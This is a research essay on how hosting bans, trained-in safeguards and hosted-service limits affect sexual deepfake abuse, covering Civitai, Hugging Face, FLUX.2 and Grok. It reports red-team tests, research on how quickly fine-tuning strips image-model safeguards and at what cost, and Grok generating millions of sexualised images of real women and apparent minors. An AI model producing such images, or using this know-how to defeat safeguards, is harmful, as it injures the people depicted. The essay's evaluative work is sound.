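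A host's records could help test the displacement claim, but only in part. OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the 2024 election. Many of these requests must have been jokes, and one person may have made dozens. If the filter had missed one request for every hundred it refused, about 2,500 pictures would have got through. OpenAI could in principle count how many refused users tried again on ChatGPT and succeeded, which would help estimate b, the share of abusive attempts that get past the service's own safeguards. OpenAI could not see how many opened Grok or Stable Diffusion instead.

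## Civitai and Hugging Face: removing models from hosting sites

Developers cannot patch a model that people have already downloaded, but companies that host fine-tuned variants of it can still limit how people use it. Someone who wants pictures of a particular actress could train a model to draw her, but downloading someone else's variant is easier. A few websites distribute most of these variants, and site operators can delete one or close its uploader's account years after the developer published the original weights.

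Kamachee and colleagues call developers and distribution sites the bottlenecks in the supply of sexual deepfakes, because few organisations develop or distribute the models, while many people adapt and use them. They find that Civitai is by far the most prominent source of model variants specialised for explicit content. Civitai reported that in 2024 people used the site to train 446,000 small model add-ons and download 600 million images and videos.

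In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, and users copied thousands of them to Hugging Face. According to the displacement claim, such a ban changes little. Researchers and journalists have a fairly good count of the models that moved. They know much less about how many images people made before and after the ban, and almost nothing about how many people those images harmed.

### What Civitai distributed before the ban

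For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute collected the records of every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 such models, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Uploaders added almost 2,400 of them in December 2024.

Some of the people depicted were not widely known. More than 1,000 of the models also carried an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, as did 96 per cent of the roughly 2,000 models of real people that the researchers identified by hand.

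Civitai already prohibited sexual depictions of real people, but it applied the rule to pictures on the site, so a model could stay if its sample pictures were not explicit. About 14.5 per cent of the tagged models also had the tag "sexy", and only 0.2 per cent had "nude". These tags are a poor guide to how the models were used, since an uploader who wanted to keep a model online had good reason to leave such words out. The researchers generated no images with the models, for ethical reasons, and could not see what other people generated on their own computers.

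A few people did much of the uploading. One account uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders shared only one. The researchers therefore suggested banning the busiest uploaders as well as deleting their models. But a deleted model is easy to replace. Many uploaders said they had used as few as 20 photographs, and one tutorial advertised a result in 15 minutes.

Civitai had more actively enforced a different rule, its ban on models made for CSAM. It said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload such models and removed five to ten models a month. The researchers found no models advertised for photorealistic pictures of minors, and concluded that removal can work when a site looks for violations itself. Their search would have missed a model whose uploader hid its purpose.

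Hugging Face was a much smaller source of models of real people than Civitai. The researchers compared the two sites by checking 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, excluding little-used ones.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Variants checked | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Variants depicting real people | 197 (3.8%) | 1,884 (18.5%) |
| Downloads of those variants | about 78,000 a month | about 1.48 million in total |

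Wagner and Cetinić (2026), in *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*, studied Civitai as a whole, using more than 40 million user-made images and over 230,000 models. They found a disproportionate rise in explicit content and a significant number of models meant to imitate real individuals. The data do not show how much NCII people made with those models, because someone who made a sexual picture of a neighbour had little reason to post it on a site that prohibited it.

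### The ban of May 2025

Civitai tightened its rules twice that spring. In April, under pressure from payment processors, it banned several kinds of extreme sexual content. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site also stopped people from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

The second change went much further. Civitai's announcement of 22 May, *Policy Update* (2025), said it would remove every model or image based on a real person, "regardless of context or rating", including harmless portraits. Civitai said it had to finish the removals that week to continue talks with specialist payment partners. Uploaders kept access to their own files for a short time.

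Civitai also cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a new American law on intimate images, according to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The payment companies had set a more urgent deadline, and they had leverage over the whole business. Models of real people earned their makers very little directly. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell put the total tips for all 34,439 of them at about $1,500.

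Wagner and Cetinić found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the change, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. This is consistent with the Oxford count. If uploads had continued at December's rate, there would have been about 46,000 tagged models by late May, and presumably some untagged ones.

### The copies on Hugging Face

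Civitai's users had started to organise an archive on Discord earlier in May, when the company first said payment processors were forcing it to change its rules. They worked faster after the announcement. Members downloaded models from Civitai and uploaded them to Hugging Face, sometimes in bulk. In July 2025 a 404 Media journalist checked Wagner and Cetinić's list of deleted models against a website the archivists had built, and found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

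That is about a tenth of the models Civitai deleted. The share that survived somewhere must be higher, because people also kept private copies and may have used other hosts. The archivists probably saved popular models first. In the Oxford data, the 100 most downloaded models made up 0.3 per cent of the total but accounted for 9.6 per cent of downloads, so a tenth of the models could represent a much larger share of the use.

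Hugging Face was slow to act. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the models still online more than a week after 404 Media's report. It also found a model made for sexual images of a teenage-looking version of an actress, which had been available for almost five months. Someone must have uploaded it before Civitai's ban, so it is evidence of weak moderation at Hugging Face rather than displacement from Civitai.

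After Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the models it had found, the company removed some and left others online. It did not ban the few users who had uploaded much of the material. A spokeswoman said the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they knew of.

It was not entirely clear which Hugging Face guideline applied. The site prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent. The Oxford researchers also read its policy as forbidding any content published without the consent of the people in it, which would cover almost every model of a real person. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly banned such models. If the policy covers only nonconsensual sexual content, a moderator would have to show that a model was meant for sexual images, which the archivists made harder by giving their uploads meaningless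 names.

### Evidence from 2026

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) tracked prohibited models across eight hosting sites until the end of May 2026. They treated a model as prohibited if its description advertised something that at least one large site forbids or restricts, such as explicit content or copyrighted characters. They found 23,947, counting copies on different sites separately. Only 935 of these offered the likeness of a real person.

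The difference between the 935 and the Oxford study's 34,439 does not show that the ban removed nearly all such models. Wang and colleagues searched for words taken from the sites' rules, so they would have missed any model labelled only with an actress's name. They describe their total as a lower bound.

They also report a mass migration on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai first changed its rules. Nearly four-fifths of the prohibited models that the archive site added that month arrived that day. However, most of the models did not leave Civitai. Of the 8,318 prohibited models in the archive, 997 had been on Civitai and were no longer there. The rest were apparently still available where they came from. People also kept publishing prohibited models on Civitai, with 451 new ones in April and 446 in May. The April rules seem to have prompted a large backup but hardly changed where people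 published.

We can learn little from these figures about the later ban on models of real people, because it was in force for only the last days of May and the monthly counts combine all kinds of prohibited models. A monthly count of new models of real people on every large site through the rest of 2025 would be a much better test.

The 997 models are firmer evidence of displacement, because people could still get them through the archive after Civitai had removed them, sometimes long after. But they too include every kind of prohibited content, so they can't be used to count how many real people's likenesses remained available.

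Wang and colleagues also found that the archive relied on Hugging Face to store many of its files. They traced 3,820 files to 942 Hugging Face collections, uploaded by only 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the collections had a missing or empty description, and fewer than one in eight of those holding prohibited models carried Hugging Face's label for adult material. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report violations, and a user who finds an unlabelled file has little reason to report it.

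The company could look for the copies itself. Civitai identifies each file by a fingerprint computed from its contents, and Wagner and Cetinić's list included these fingerprints. An exact copy has the same fingerprint wherever it is stored. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosting sites share such lists. Matching fingerprints would miss altered or newly trained models, but it should catch many of the archivists' copies, because they wanted to preserve the originals.

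### What users lost in the move

404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of NCII, "at least temporarily". The main reason to expect this is that an archived copy lacks much of what made the original easy to use.

Models of a particular person became harder to find. On Civitai, people could search for an actress by name and see sample pictures. On Hugging Face, neither a copied model's name nor its page showed whom it depicted, so visitors had to know about the separate archive site. This may have hindered curious newcomers, but it was a small obstacle for anyone already in the community, and Transformer's reporters said they had no difficulty finding the material.

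**The audience** probably shrank as well. The archivists' Discord channel had hundreds of members, whereas users had downloaded the tagged models on Civitai millions of times. However, Wang and colleagues report that prohibited models averaged 23,023 downloads in the archive and 1,549 on Civitai. The archive's figure is weak evidence of a large new audience, because it may include downloads from the original site and archivists tend to save models that are already popular.

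Removal made prohibited models less convenient for some users, but companies that run models for customers over the internet later made them convenient again. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 prohibited models in the catalogues of two such companies, and more than a third of these came from the archive. Customers can use the models without downloading them or owning a powerful computer. The companies do not publish usage figures, and most of the models were for sexualised images in general or for copyrighted characters.

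The removals may have reduced the creation of new models most, because an archive preserves old models but doesn't make new ones. Civitai had run a bounty system in which users could request a model of a specific person and reward the best one with a virtual currency bought with real money. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one bounty for a private person with no significant presence online. Ending such requests matters more to someone like her than whether 5,000 models of other people remain available.

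Commissions can continue elsewhere, though. Wang and colleagues describe a group of 668 linked models whose makers took orders through shared online documents and listed 914 completed commissions. Those models were mainly for pornography and fictional characters, but the same arrangement would work for models of real people. Many other makers linked to outside sites where they sold images, models or training. Payment companies could put pressure on those sites too.

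A count of surviving models cannot show how much abuse survived, because that depends on how much of the earlier use those models accounted for and how much of that use continued after they moved to the archive. If the surviving tenth of the models had accounted for 60 per cent of earlier use, and 30 per cent of that continued, 18 per cent of all earlier use would remain. If they had accounted for only 20 per cent, and half of that continued, 10 per cent would remain. Nobody has measured either share, and the calculation leaves out newly trained models and copies already on people's computers.

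The ban could not reach those private copies, so its benefit would have come from its effect on people who had not yet downloaded a model and on models not yet made.

The number of victims is even harder to estimate. A count of public models could overstate it, because several models may depict the same woman and some users may have made only harmless portraits. The count would also miss private people whose abusers train models at home and never upload them.

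### Undressing tools on Hugging Face

By 2026 an abuser often did not need a model trained to depict a particular person, because image-editing models work from an uploaded photograph. Hugging Face makes many of these models available through Spaces, small web applications that run in a browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested them for AI Forensics, a group that investigates technology companies.

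Researchers tested nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that ranked highest in Hugging Face's default order, which sorts by "relevance". They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and made one basic request for a fake nude. Seven complied. The tools were prominent but not necessarily the most popular, though Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, describes them as the most used editing tools on the site.

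The researchers also used a language model to review the code of widely liked Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3 per cent checked the finished output, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) puts the number of Spaces reviewed at nearly 500.

To find out what people wanted from such tools, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded the requests for a week. The Spaces generated nothing and always returned an error message. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. They sorted these with an AI model and checked some of the results by hand.

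| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women were the targets of 95 per cent of requests to undress or sexualise someone. Recognisable public figures accounted for only 3.6 per cent, whereas models of famous women dominated downloads on Civitai. A ban on models of named people offers no protection against an editing tool, because the tool needs only one photograph.

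The 73 per cent figure is doubtful as a lower bound, although Bouchaud and Semenzin consider it one because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. Someone determined to get a sexual image may have reworded the request after each error, while someone restoring a family photograph would probably have gone to another tool. The researchers deliberately recorded nothing that could identify users, so they could not say how many people sent the 1,081 requests. They also could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people rather than AI-generated ones. The experiment is good evidence that many requests to these tools are abusive, but it measured attempts, not images made or people harmed.

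It also doesn't show that these users came to Hugging Face because another service had refused them, but it does show how easily a refused user could switch. Running an open-weight model at home requires a suitable computer and some preparation, while using a Space requires neither. Unmoderated Spaces therefore probably raise d, the share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere, by more than the downloadable weights do on their own. If Hugging Face moderated its Spaces, d could fall even if the weights remained public.

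### Pressure on Hugging Face and its sale to Nvidia

Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some makers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. It also said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the senior minority member of the Joint Economic Committee, cited both statements from a WIRED report in a letter of 30 July 2026. She asked whether the company had ever tried such filtering, how many tools it had removed, and how a victim could report one. She set a deadline of 20 August, and Hugging Face does not appear to have published a reply.

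The company's technical objection is plausible. Other people write the code for the roughly 1.5 million Spaces, so no single filter would fit them all. But Hugging Face could test a tool without watching every request. In a 5 August update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics said it had built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to produce NCII. Hugging Face could use something similar to decide which editing tools to list or run, and could require their makers to add a filter.

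Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the case to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the French police service that receives reports of illegal online content. Loupia reported the referral on 30 July, two days after AI Forensics published its findings.

Huang (2026), who runs Nvidia, announced on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the chipmaker had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. It is unclear whether the sale has closed, and Hugging Face does not appear to have announced a new policy on models of real people since then. Huang promised that the site would remain open and keep supporting open-weight models from every developer. That promise would still allow Hugging Face to delete variants made for NCII or to require filters on the tools it runs.

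## FLUX.2: open weights with safeguards trained in

Developers can train safeguards into a model before they publish its weights, whereas a hosting site can delete an abusive variant only after someone has made it. Black Forest Labs, a German company whose founders include Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, who worked on Stable Diffusion, tried this with FLUX.2, a family of image generators that it began to release in November 2025.

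The company had reason to train safeguards into FLUX.2, because abusers had used its earlier models to make sexual deepfakes. FLUX.2 can also edit uploaded photographs, an ability that undressing tools rely on.

### The four layers

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes safeguards at four stages. Before training, the company filters several categories of nude and pornographic pictures out of the data and works with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known CSAM. Like Mostaque in 2022, the company worries that a model can combine lawful features into an unlawful picture. It does not say how strict the filter is, and the European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* lists no data sources for the largest model, FLUX.2 dev. Outsiders therefore can't search the training set as they searched LAION-5B.

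After the main training, the company fine-tunes the model in several rounds to suppress particular concepts, whether a user types a request or uploads a picture. Unlike the optional filter on the first Stable Diffusion, this suppression is part of the weights, so removing it means retraining the model.

**The licence** is the third layer. Black Forest Labs says it releases its most capable open-weight models under enforceable licences that forbid unlawful use and require anyone running the models to use filters. It supplies filters they can use. On its own hosted services, it runs the filters, reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation cases, and attaches a record of origin to each image.

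The licence terms vary with the size of the model. FLUX.2 dev, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and the two 9-billion-parameter "klein" models have a non-commercial licence. The two 4-billion-parameter klein models, the smallest, use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the files with few conditions. Black Forest Labs' model card, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, tells users not to create non-consensual intimate imagery, but also states that nothing in the card restricts or modifies the licence. According to The Decoder's *Flux 2 small brings AI image generation and editing*, businesses can use the 4-billion-parameter model without restrictions. That model also fits on a good home graphics card, so the model that people can most easily run in private has the least restrictive licence.

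Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026) also addresses people who use modified versions of its models. It is doubtful whether the policy binds someone who received the weights under Apache 2.0 and never agreed to anything else. This hardly matters for an anonymous abuser, who would ignore any licence. It matters more for a company that runs an undressing app on FLUX.2, because a breach of licence would give Black Forest Labs a claim against an identifiable business with assets.

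In the fourth layer, the company monitors its hosted services and the wider developer community for misuse, sends takedown requests to websites and businesses, and can ban users. It does not publish how many takedown requests it has sent or how many succeeded. It concedes that it cannot fully withdraw a model after release.

### What the Cinder tests measured

Black Forest Labs commissioned an outside contractor, Cinder, to test each of the five FLUX.2 models before release. Cinder tried to obtain NCII and CSAM with about 3,800 direct and disguised prompts, some accompanied by photographs. People then judged the results. For NCII, they considered whether the picture showed someone undressed and whether that person was still identifiable.

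The company reported three main results in February 2026:

- The FLUX.2 models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models, including models that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had developed or funded.
- Post-training cut failures by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from partway through its development.
- Standard moderation around the model could remove nearly all the remaining failures.

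The comparison with earlier checkpoints is the better evidence that post-training works, because the company was comparing versions of its own models. But the reductions ranged widely, from 77 per cent, which leaves 23 of every 100 earlier failures, to 98 per cent, which leaves two. The klein models had the fewest failures, which is encouraging because the company expects people to run them at home more often than the other models.

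Competing models differ in their training data and abilities as well as their safeguards, so the tenfold gap has several possible causes. The company charted each model's failures relative to the worst performer, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, which shows that FLUX.2 failed much less often but not how often it failed. If a competitor fails on half of all hostile prompts, FLUX.2 fails on 5 per cent, and someone who makes 20 independent tries has a 64 per cent chance of success. If the competitor fails on 5 per cent, FLUX.2 fails on 0.5 per cent, and the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The absolute rate matters more for FLUX.2 than for Midjourney because nobody can suspend a person for repeated attempts on their own computer.

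It is also unclear whether each model was tested on all 3,800 prompts. If the prompts were split among the five FLUX.2 models and at least three competitors, each model received at most 475 on average. A model that failed none of 475 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 0.6 per cent.

Moderation around the model helps only if whoever runs the model applies it. An abuser running the model at home won't apply it, and AI Forensics found that few Hugging Face Spaces do.

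The largest gap in the evidence is that Cinder tested the models only as Black Forest Labs published them. The company says the evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", and expects that undoing the safeguards will take more skill, data and computing power than with other models. That is plausible, but it offers no measurement to support it. Kamachee and colleagues argue that testing a model by sending it prompts is suitable for a hosted service, whose users can only send prompts, but misses much of the risk from open weights. Black Forest Labs also encourages modification by offering the weights for "customization and fine-tuning" in its *FLUX.2 klein* announcement, so even its ordinary customers will often use a version that Cinder never tested.

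The law only partly explains the omission. Testers in many countries could not legally train a model on images of child abuse, but researchers have tested other safeguards by retraining models on adult pornography.

### Research on safeguards that resist modification

Most methods for suppressing a concept fail quickly when someone retrains the model. In *PATRONUS*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that one earlier defence failed after about two steps of harmful fine-tuning and another after about ten, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. They aimed to build a defence that would last much longer and leave harmless pictures unaffected.

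Their defence held against up to 500 steps and 2,000 training samples. Beyond that, the model occasionally produced unsafe images. They calculate that an attacker would need ten times as much data and 25 times as much computation as before. They accept that no defence can stop someone with unlimited resources, who could train a new model.

In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) similarly wanted a model that could not relearn a forbidden subject but could still learn permitted ones. An older method blocked relearning strongly but made the model much worse at harmless subjects, so they accepted somewhat weaker protection to keep the model more useful. Kamachee and colleagues credit the GIFT method with resisting up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content.

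The protection weakened sooner in some tests. When Abdalla and colleagues tried to teach the model a forbidden painting style, the defence blocked it completely for only about 600 steps. After that, the model could produce pictures close to the examples but could not apply the style to a new subject. This partial protection could still frustrate an abuser, who usually wants a new picture of a particular person. However, the test on sexual content used only 40 images, half for building the defence and half for attacking it, so it is weak evidence of how the defence would hold up against an attacker with thousands.

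Both teams worked with versions of Stable Diffusion 1, which is far smaller than FLUX.2 dev and has a different design. Black Forest Labs does not say that it uses either method. Its post describes suppressing concepts, which was also the aim of the defences that failed within a few steps.

Casper and colleagues estimate that even 2,500 steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost only tens of dollars. The defences probably deter people who lack the skill or suitable pictures more than they deter experts.

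But one expert can strip the safeguards from a model for everybody else. If that takes 100 hours and 10,000 people download the result, the effort comes to 36 seconds per user. Resistance to modification therefore protects far more people if hosting sites remove the stripped copies, and Black Forest Labs relies on Hugging Face and Civitai to do so.

### How published models and their derivatives behave

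Laboratory tests usually cover a few well-known models, but in *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more than 200 text-to-image models published on Hugging Face. They used three established kinds of attack, all made through the prompt.

Many derivatives kept a meaningful degree of safety even though nobody had added a separate safeguard to them. Adapting a model can weaken its safeguards, but this didn't happen to every derivative, and the damage varied among those it affected. This supports developers' efforts to make the original weights safer, since some of the benefit can survive when other people adapt the model.

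Han and colleagues also found a group of high-risk models, some of which openly advertised sexual content. Others looked harmless, and their unsafe behaviour appeared only under systematic testing, so a hosting site that relies on names and descriptions would miss them. The researchers reported the worst cases to Hugging Face.

The average safety of derivatives is a better guide to what ordinary users will encounter by accident than to what a determined abuser can obtain. If 190 of 200 derivatives were safe, a person who wanted a forbidden picture would look for one of the other ten, and forum users would probably tell him which to use.

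Researchers often use an automatic detector to decide whether an attack has succeeded. Han and colleagues found that detectors alone substantially overestimate the practical risk, because they also count as successes garbled pictures and pictures that no longer show what the attacker asked for. Cinder's use of human judges is therefore an advantage, and some published failure rates for other models may be too high.

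Nobody appears to have published a count of explicit FLUX.2 variants like the one for Stable Diffusion 2. Such a count, adjusted for the number of harmless variants, would test the company's expectation better than running more prompts on the original model.

FLUX.2's effect on total abuse also depends on its competitors. Black Forest Labs had Cinder test other companies' models to estimate the marginal risk of releasing FLUX.2. FLUX.2 does well by that standard, but the results also show that a frustrated user could download several capable models that fail more than ten times as often. A low marginal risk is also easier to achieve when competing models have poor safeguards.

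If FLUX.2 makes better pictures than its competitors, users may lose more by leaving it than they did by leaving Stable Diffusion 2.0. But better pictures would also give them more reason to try to remove its safeguards.

### Staged release as a route to open weights

In a staged release, a developer can let customers fine-tune the model on its servers before making the weights public. One advantage over testing by a contractor is that the developer can see what customers try, while a contractor has to guess what thousands of users will do.

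Kamachee and colleagues warn policymakers that staged release may burden small developers and academics more than large companies. A university group can upload a file to Hugging Face at almost no cost, but to stage a release it would have to run servers, manage accounts and pay people to look for misuse. A rule that required staging could therefore mean that open releases come mainly from companies that already sell access.

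Developers of open-weight models seldom report taking this route. For the ten video generators that Kamachee and colleagues examined, the technical reports and licences mention the main safeguards as follows:

| Safeguard | Models for which the developer mentions it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Filtering or curating the training data | 4, each in less than a paragraph |
| Post-training safeguards | 1 |
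| Evaluation for sexual content | 1 |
| Evaluation after harmful fine-tuning | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| NCII addressed in the licence | 5 |

Developers most often mention the licence, which takes little effort to write but is hard to enforce. Some may have done more than they reported. Kamachee and colleagues read only English documents. They also wrote to all ten developers, and the only one that replied said it had filtered some data and run some evaluations. Black Forest Labs has disclosed a good deal about FLUX.2 by comparison.

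### FLUX 3 and what the company keeps on its servers

Black Forest Labs announced FLUX 3, a single system for images, video with sound, and robot control, in July 2026. VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX 3* reports that the video and robotics models went first to applicants the company had approved, and that nobody could download any weights at launch. The company promised open weights later in the year, including FLUX 3 Dev, which would cover all these abilities.

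This looks like staged release, but the company did not present it as a safety measure. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently limited access to new models, ostensibly for security reasons, but it reports no such reason from Black Forest Labs. The company also does not appear to have said that it used the early-access period to study misuse.

Black Forest Labs has since released some of the weights. Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the company's announcements of FLUX 3 Action, an open-weight model for robots, in September, and of FLUX 3 Image Klein, a small image generator and editor, on 15 October. The image model runs on graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory. Under its licence, companies with annual revenue under $5 million can use it commercially for free, and larger ones must pay.

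The company describes the same approach to safety as before, with filtered data, targeted fine-tuning and another evaluation by Cinder. It says the model showed "substantially fewer vulnerabilities" than other popular open-weight models, but this time gives no figures. It again offers a version for fine-tuning, with training tools available on the day of release, and again reports no test of how fine-tuning affects the safeguards.

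FLUX 3 Image (the larger image generator) and FLUX 3 Video remain hosted services for ordinary users. Black Forest Labs' November list of its open-weight models did not include FLUX 3 Dev. In December the company launched FLUX 3.1 Image through its own app and API, and offered businesses paid licences to fine-tune FLUX weights and run them on their own machines.

Rombach has argued for openness. At a G7 meeting he urged governments and industry to make open and responsible development the norm, and his company says open models promote competition, innovation and security. These reasons don't explain why the company withholds some of its weights. It most likely does so for commercial reasons, since small free models attract developers and the company earns money from hosted access and licences. It sold its first generation of models in much the same way, offering the best one only through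 an API.

The arrangement may still limit abuse, because the company can filter requests to its strongest image and video models and close accounts. If it publishes FLUX 3 Dev as promised, it will give up that control over a model that can make both video and still images.

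## Grok: a hosted service with weak limits

Black Forest Labs published its weights and tried to build limits into them. Elon Musk's company xAI instead runs Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, on its own servers, so it could have refused any request for a picture. But in the winter of 2025–26, Grok turned photographs of real people into sexualised images on a very large scale and posted them publicly.

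### How the wave began

A user on X can tag Grok's account in a reply to someone else's post, and Grok replies publicly in the same thread. By May 2025 some users were asking Grok to show women in other people's photographs wearing bikinis or lingerie, and it produced the images. In August xAI gave the separate Grok website a "Spicy Mode" for adult content, including full nudity, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

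Such requests multiplied in late December, after X introduced a feature for altering pictures. On 28 December, Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls. In early January it posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards". *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that post as news of a fix. A chatbot's apology is weak evidence of what the company's staff knew or were doing.

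On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from an analytics company to count the pictures Grok posted on X. They found more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, up 14-fold from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Musk's post, the new feature and the news coverage probably all contributed, but their effects can't be separated using the count.

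Most of these requests were replies to the people in the photographs or to others who had posted them. In AI Forensics' sample, 95 per cent of the posts that tagged Grok were replies to someone else, and 83 per cent of the people making requests appeared to be men. Plain requests succeeded without a workaround.

### How many images, and of whom

Several groups estimated how much of the output was sexualised. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result. AI Forensics collected another 20,000, mostly from before the surge. Fortune (2026) reports a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who followed Grok's account for 24 hours.

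| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share of images | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | none given |
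| Oh | 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | 85% | 6,700 an hour |

The shares differ partly because the Center included anyone in underwear or swimwear, while Conger and colleagues counted only women and aimed for a cautious figure. Neither total is a count of NCII, because some people must have asked for pictures of themselves or of invented characters. SpaceDaily notes that the Center did not say how many images lacked consent. The number of victims is also unknown, since users could request many images of one woman.

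The Center's sample contained 101 sexualised images of apparent children, about 0.5 per cent, from which the Center estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further uncertainty. Some of these images may fall outside the legal definition of CSAM, because the Center's criteria included swimwear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported a higher share, 2 per cent, but its figure covers everyone whom Google's Gemini model judged to be 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing.

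Even the lowest estimate is far above any figure researchers had recorded on websites devoted to such material. The five other leading sites in Oh's comparison averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos until it closed in 2025, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. These comparisons somewhat understate the output of other tools, because many undressing apps deliver pictures privately, where outsiders can't count them. Many of Grok's images were also milder than the videos on MrDeepFakes.

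### What X and xAI restricted

The companies narrowed access in steps.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | Only paying users could get pictures from Grok's account on X | Free image generation in the Grok app and on its website |
| 14 January | X barred everyone, including subscribers, from using that account to put real people into revealing clothing | The app and website |
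| By 19 March | xAI limited image generation in the app and on the website to subscribers | Use by subscribers |

Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) confirms that the first step, a paywall, did not apply to the standalone app. Critics said that X was now charging for abuse. *Grok'd*, an analysis by CIR, an organisation that investigates online harm, says that a paywall is no substitute for filters but does make users traceable. People who have given billing details are easier to identify and will find it harder to return after a ban.

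The paywall changed who used the public tool. Verified users made 22 per cent of the images in AI Forensics' data before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. If existing subscribers had kept making images at the same rate and nobody new had subscribed, the total would have dropped by 78 per cent.

The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half to under 10 per cent by 13–14 January. AI Forensics took this as a sign that X had added some safeguards. But X announced its ban on such edits only on 14 January, so either it had tightened the filters earlier without saying so, or subscribers were requesting different images than free users had. If the total did drop to 22 per cent of its former level, and the share from 53 per cent to 10, then public output of such images fell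 to about 4 per cent of its earlier level (0.22 × 10/53).

That figure is only an illustration. The craze may have been fading anyway, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by 12 January. But the people the paywall excluded had made most of the pictures, and they stopped making them in public within days, so the restrictions very likely contributed.

The ban of 14 January was enforced unevenly. X said it had put measures in place to stop edits of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026), but several reports suggested that the measures were not yet working. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. TechSpot reports that in tests The Verge, a technology site, could still undress images of real women in Britain with free accounts, although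 X had said it was blocking such requests there to comply with the law.

The larger gap remained in Grok's own app and website. On 20 January AI Forensics could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals. It also analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Some showed people who appeared to be minors, which it referred to the French authorities. AI Forensics doesn't describe the conversations as a random sample, so they show what the service would produce but not how often people asked for it.

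### What researchers found in February and March

In the fullest study of what remained on X, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (November 2026), Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. They used ten research accounts to check Grok's replies page at random times of day. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of the conversations, and the images were still available in 50,041.

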